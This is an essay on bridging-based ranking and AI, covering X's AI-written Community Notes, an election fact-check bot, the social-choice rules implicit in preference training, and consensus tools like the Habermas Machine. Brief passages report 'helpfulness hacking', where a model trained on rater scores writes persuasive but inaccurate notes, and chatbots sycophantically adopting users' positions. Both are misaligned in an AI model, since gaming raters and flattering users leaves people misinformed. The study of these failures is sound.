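Community Notes was supposed to move decisions about misinformation from the company to its users. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of that power by writing most of the notes itself. In 2024, the top 1% of human authors already wrote almost a third of the Helpful notes, according to Indicator. But they were hundreds of people with different interests and opinions, whereas X's six accounts use the same software. If Grok makes an error about a subject, all six may repeat it, and a change to the model could affect half of the published notes at once.

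Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses only the public interface, under the same admission rules and quotas as everyone else, and that human raters still decide what appears. X has also released the code, so outsiders can inspect the prompts. But the specially trained version of Grok gets most of its behaviour from training, so its short prompt reveals less about it.

X also has advantages over outsiders under the same rules. Outsiders have to pay to use Grok or to search X, where much of the evidence for notes is, and few volunteers could afford 240,000 drafts a month. A good record unlocks the XXL feed and the live ratings that the Deletion Model requires, so X's early success brings it further advantages. In DiResta's data, X's bots were first on 90% of the posts that another AI writer also covered.

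### A bot for the midterms

DiResta has studied election rumours for years, and before the 2026 midterms she built an AI writer to answer them. She describes it in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. The bot watches for note requests about US elections, searches for evidence and drafts corrections. Several models check each other's work, and she approves each note herself before it goes to the raters.

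Finding the facts was harder than she expected. Rules about polling hours or voter ID are on official websites, but many state and local government sites block automated visitors. Officials often respond to rumours on Facebook or X, where her bot often can't read the answer, so it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information somewhere accessible. For a new rumour, such as a video that seems to show a poll worker cheating, there may be nothing to find until someone has investigated, and the officials who could do that are busy on election day.

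Raters may not agree on the facts even when they are available. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press and California's governor disputed the claims of rigging, and fact-checkers quickly published corrections. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that X displayed none of the roughly fifty Community Notes written to debunk the rumour. Both people and AI systems had written notes, but too few raters on both sides would accept a correction.

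## Bridging as a rule for training AI and choosing its outputs

On X, human raters judge each AI-written note before it appears, but they can't review every answer a chatbot gives. To get answers that people on both sides accept, a developer would have to build cross-group agreement into the principles the model follows, the scores used to train it, or an automated step that chooses among several drafts.

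### How training turns many raters into one

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to predict human judgments of AI outputs, giving each answer a single score. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

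The usual reward model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer y to answer z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Unlike the Community Notes model, this formula has no rater factor. If 60 people always prefer y and 40 always prefer z, it treats them like 100 undecided people who each lean slightly towards y.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that this combines people's preferences in an opaque way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify the voting rule it implicitly uses. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, training ranks answers by their Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer the answer to a randomly drawn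 alternative. It does so because the best-fitting rewards must reproduce each answer's average win rate, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

Ordinary preference training follows the Borda rule, which favours broadly acceptable answers, so it already leans towards compromise. But many developers first reduce each comparison to a single label by majority vote. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a unanimous one.

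### One prompt and three answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should raise taxes on the rich. The raters are a group of 60 who mostly favour higher taxes and a group of 40 who mostly oppose them. Answer A argues for the increase, B gives the best case for each side, and C says only that voters should decide.

| Answer | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Average | Minimum | Product |
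|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | **61%** | 10% | 0.095 |
| B | 65% | 50% | 59% | 50% | **0.325** |
| C | 55% | 55% | 55% | **55%** | 0.303 |

Each rule picks a different answer. B gets two fewer approvals overall than A, but 20 instead of four in the smaller group. C gets four fewer approvals overall than B and only two more in the smaller group, and it gives the user almost no information.

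Suppose the same people instead compare the answers in pairs, as in standard training. Everyone in the larger group ranks them A, B, C. In the smaller group, 38 people rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, B, A. (Someone can prefer B to C without approving either.) A beats each of the others 60 to 40, so its Borda score is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 98% against C, an average of 69%, and wins. But if the developer reduces each comparison to a majority label, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first. Using majority labels may look like data cleaning, but it determines whether the model learns the balanced answer or the one-sided one.

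B's lead also depends on C, which hardly anyone prefers. If C makes up less than about a fifth of the candidate answers, B gets too few wins against it and A takes the lead, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues warn about this in their survey, because a language model tends to reword the same answer many times and can fill the comparisons with near-copies.

The last stage of training can magnify a small difference in reward. In the standard formula, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favors higher-reward answers. Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely and B's reward is 0.3 higher. When the trained model gives one of the two, it gives B 57% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 10.

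### Letting the public choose the principles

Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles, called a constitution, which a language model uses to judge answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write the principles and used a bridging score to select among them. The project was a collaboration between the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

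The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis to vote on statements and submitted 1,127 of their own. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not fulfil, such as keeping up with current events, which left 275. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' approval rates, and took them from the top until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, and since no approval rate can exceed 100%, every chosen statement had the support of at least 72% of each group.

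*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is wrong about the selection rule. A statement approved by 100% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would have had about 79% approval overall but a score of only 0.40. The description may fit the outcome better, because participants agreed on most things. On the typical statement, "agree" and "disagree" votes were about 75 percentage points apart, so ranking by overall approval might have produced a similar list.

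Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's list and the other Anthropic's. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which its constitution mentions. Its answers to political survey questions matched those of every political group less closely, by 2 to 3 points, apparently because it declined to answer more often. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

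The experiment shows that a public process can produce a usable constitution, but not that bridging made the model better, because Huang and colleagues did not train a third model on principles chosen by majority vote. They also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, and they did not specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles.

### Writing a statement for a group

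A language model can also write a statement on behalf of a particular group. In the system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built at DeepMind, small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how far each person would agree with each draft, given that person's own opinion, and the system chose the draft with the highest value of

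((1/n) Σ u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is a person's predicted agreement and n is the number of people. This is the p-mean described earlier, with p = 1 − α, applied to individuals instead of the two sides of a split. It ranks drafts by the average at α = 0, by the product at α = 1, and by the minimum as α grows without limit.

The version that used the average worked well. People preferred its statements to the best opinions written by group members more than 65% of the time. On questions that divided the group, it found a statement everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of rounds, compared with 32% for the same language model without the ranking step.

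However, the choice of formula made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues asked people to rate statements chosen by average, product or minimum predicted agreement, and no rule did best on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only statistically significant difference was that statements chosen by the average had higher minimum agreement than those chosen by the minimum. The rules probably performed similarly because the drafts were all attempts at compromise, so each rule chose among similar statements. The predictions were also imperfect, and the minimum rule scores each statement by only the lowest one.

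Google DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, also lets people criticize a statement so that the AI can revise it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced the system in a study with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest lead.

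The Habermas Machine, despite its purpose, selects statements by the Schulze voting rule rather than a bridging score. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that it applies the rule in two stages. The system generates 16 drafts, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps the Schulze winner, repeating this process until it has four winners. The members then rank those four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one. If one option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, the rule always selects it. On the tax question it would pick A, which 36 of the 40 people in the smaller group don't approve.

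The original study found that, on average across its experiments, minority opinions influenced the winning statements. But the voting rule doesn't guarantee this for any particular group. As with Bakker's system, the compromise probably comes more from how the AI writes the drafts than from the voting rule used to pick a winner.

Chooi and colleagues propose a rule that gives such a guarantee, the proportional veto core. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up a large enough share of all possible statements. Larger groups need a smaller share. A group with 40% of the people has to agree on more than 60% of the alternatives, and a group with 5% on more than 95%.

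Suppose a language model produces A, B and C equally often. Everyone in the group of 40 prefers both B and C to A, and those two make up 67% of what the model produces, so the group can block A. The 98 people who prefer B to C can block C. The 60 who prefer A to B can't block B, because A makes up only 33% of the output and they would need more than 40%, so B is the only answer left. No one had to name the groups, since the rule applies to any set of people who agree.

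The guarantee depends on the language model that supplies the alternatives. If the model produced A half the time, the group of 40 could no longer block A. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants must accept the source of the statements, and suggest a neutral model or one that imitates a random member of the population. They tested the rule only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. In those tests, the Schulze rule could choose statements that the veto core would exclude. Statements that an AI wrote as common ground usually did well if the AI was tuned to the population.

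### Community feedback as a training signal

Community Notes already has hundreds of millions of ratings from people whose disagreements the algorithm has mapped. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using them to train AI note writers, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes. The method has three steps:

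1. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of raters would rate a draft note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept.
3. Use that intercept as the reward when training the language model.

The first two steps resemble the simulated jury behind Supernotes, but that jury can only choose among finished drafts, while training changes what the model writes.

Predicting each side's ratings separately matters because an average would hide who approves. Suppose one side supplies 80% of the ratings. The reward model predicts an average rating of 0.9 from that side and 0.7 from the other for draft X, and 1.0 and 0.3 for draft Y. Both drafts average 0.86 overall, so a reward model that pooled everyone would score them equally. With the two sides equally far from the centre, an offset of 0.34 and no penalties, X's note intercept is 0.46 and Y's is 0.31, so training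 would favour X.

Li and colleagues report no experiment, and they point out two ways the method could go wrong. A model trained to score well with raters may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It may also settle on one bland, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style, framing or research, but this could reward notes that are new but no better.

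By June 2026 X was using something similar. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* describes CN Grok, a model that drafts many of X's own AI notes and is specially trained using information about what people previously found helpful. The paper doesn't specify the reward, so CN Grok may or may not be trained on the note intercept. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the training, although X could compare CN Grok with ordinary Grok because its system could submit a note by each on a random 10% of posts.

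The model that screens these drafts for likely helpfulness comes closer to bridging. X trained it to predict Helpful status, which depends on the note intercept, so X is already using a predicted bridging result to choose an AI system's outputs. Collaborative Notes also use people's feedback, but De and colleagues describe a process that uses it to revise the draft, not the model, so the feedback doesn't carry over to the next note.

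Outsiders may struggle to fill the gap in the evidence because X prohibits using its content to train or fine-tune foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

### Alternatives to one agreed answer

One rival rule maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. It takes the minimum of rewards instead of approval rates, and it has the same weakness for answers like C. It also assumes that a given reward means the same satisfaction in every group. Bakker and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity, but people's choices between pairs of answers can't confirm it.

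The other rival methods don't assume a single best answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 60% of people prefer A to B, then reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A above B. Two models are nearly enough for the tax question, one with 60% of the weight that ranks the answers A, B, C and one with 40% that ranks them B, C, A. Together they match the raters exactly on A versus B and A versus C, and are off by two percentage points on B versus C.

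Unlike training one reward model per group, this method needs no information about who the raters are. This is an advantage because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and small groups may supply too few ratings. The paper proves that the number of reward models required depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of raters. In its experiments, sets of reward models matched the raters' disagreement better than any single reward could.

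The developer still has to decide how to use several models that disagree. If the chatbot picks a model at random in proportion to its weight, 60% of users get an argument for higher taxes and 40% get the balanced answer. That represents the population accurately, but each user sees only one answer and doesn't know it was chosen at random. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Position* that matching the spread of opinion means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

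Sorensen and colleagues describe two further options, in which a model presents every reasonable answer or adopts a perspective that the user chooses. Presenting several views avoids picking a winner, but someone must decide which views are reasonable, and a careless choice gives a fringe claim equal standing with a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help, though Sorensen and colleagues say language models struggled with this at the time. Answer B on taxes, which the product selected, is a small example of presenting several views. Bridging is therefore compatible with this approach if the candidates include balanced answers.

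Personalization would give each side the answer it likes. That works much better for someone who wants help with a speech than for someone who wants to understand an issue, who can end up in an echo chamber. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that chatbots already tend towards this by agreeing with whatever a user says. A system can then express many views across its users while showing each user only their own. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, both tended to move towards the user's position on contested questions and were poor at giving principled reasons for changing their own.

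### Agreement or numbers

More people approve A than B, so anyone who trains a model to give B needs a reason to put agreement above numbers.

The main reason not to train an AI simply on what the majority prefers is that the same people may lose every time, whereas a party that loses an election can win the next one. If raters split 60 to 40 in the same way on many questions and the reward follows the majority, the smaller group gets an answer it dislikes on all of them. People in that group may still have to use the system at work or school. *Deep mechanism design* makes the general point that simple majority rule in AI training can disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views.

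Legitimacy is a related reason to use bridging. Huang and colleagues argue that principles with support in every group are less likely to be rejected by people who feel ignored. Conitzer and colleagues likewise expect a principled way of combining feedback to be fairer and more widely accepted, but their argument covers voting rules in general, not bridging in particular. None of the experiments described here tested whether people trust a model more when its training uses bridging instead of majority vote.

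The argument for weighting groups by size is that every person should count equally. If a rule gives groups of 60 and 40 people the same influence, each member of the smaller group has 1.5 times the influence of someone in the larger one. With groups of 90 and 10, each has nine times the influence. This extra influence is easier to defend when the smaller group has a lot at stake than when it merely holds an unusual opinion, and approval rates don't distinguish the two cases.

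The minimum also lets a tiny group veto an answer that everyone else wants, as does the product to a lesser extent. The proportional veto core addresses this problem best because a group's power to block an answer grows with its size, but so far the evidence for it comes from proofs and tests on simulated people.

A veto also favours the status quo. When Huang and colleagues left out a principle for lack of agreement, the model's behaviour on that subject came from its other principles and from the rest of its training, which participants never voted on. A principle protecting an unpopular minority could be left out in this way while the model's existing behaviour continued unexamined. Developers could reduce this bias by showing participants the model's current behaviour and asking them to rate it as one of the options.

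Li and colleagues themselves raise the objection that bridging can favor bland answers, and the minimum's choice of C shows how this happens. Critics of the Borda rule make the same objection to ordinary preference training. Bakker and colleagues found a partial remedy. They asked people to rate the quality of each statement separately from their agreement with it, and trained the language model only on statements with high quality ratings. They then used agreement only to choose among drafts from this model, which had learned to write well. The method depends on raters giving an empty answer a low quality rating even when they agree with it.

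Every bridging rule also depends on which people and divisions it includes. If developers measure only party, a model could satisfy both parties while giving answers that most young people or most disabled people reject. Rules that need no named groups, such as the veto core, remove part of this problem, but they can't protect people who never took part. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with the technology and could not balance their sample by race because the survey company did not record it. Coordinated raters could also distort a training signal, which could affect every later conversation instead of one note.

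### When agreement hides a dispute

People can approve the same words and mean different things by them. Participants in the constitution project wanted an AI that is as unbiased as possible, but two groups could both support that principle and still disagree about which answer on taxes is biased. Huang and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest asking people to judge specific cases as well as general principles. Computing a score from people's ratings of actual answers would reveal disagreements that are hidden when they rate only principles.

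Some critics object to the pursuit of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument against the Habermas Machine that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so optimizing for it may undermine the free exchange of reasons. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members never come to share the same goals. On this view, training an AI towards supposedly common values may impose one group's values on everyone else.

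The best reply is that common ground can include an accurate description of the disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of a statement that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another. That statement could then set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. Both sides can approve it without giving anything up. But a bridging score alone will not produce such a statement. The developer has to make sure that some candidate statements describe the dispute, and that raters judge whether the description is fair to them rather than whether they like every view in it.

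Even so, the answers to some questions should not depend on approval at all. If most of the smaller group believed that the moon landing was faked, a bridging reward would favour an evasive answer over a correct one. Defenders of bridging can respond by using it only for contested questions of value and training the model on evidence for questions of fact. Sorensen and colleagues draw a similar line between correct answers, which are conclusively verifiable or have overwhelming agreement, and reasonable ones, which have significant support or suggestive evidence.

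The restriction is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to whoever sorts the questions. Ratings can show that people disagree about an answer, but not whether they disagree about facts or values, and many questions involve both. For example, evidence can help settle whether higher taxes on the rich would reduce investment, but how much lost investment is acceptable for a more equal society is a question of values. A chatbot asked about taxes has to deal with both in the same reply.
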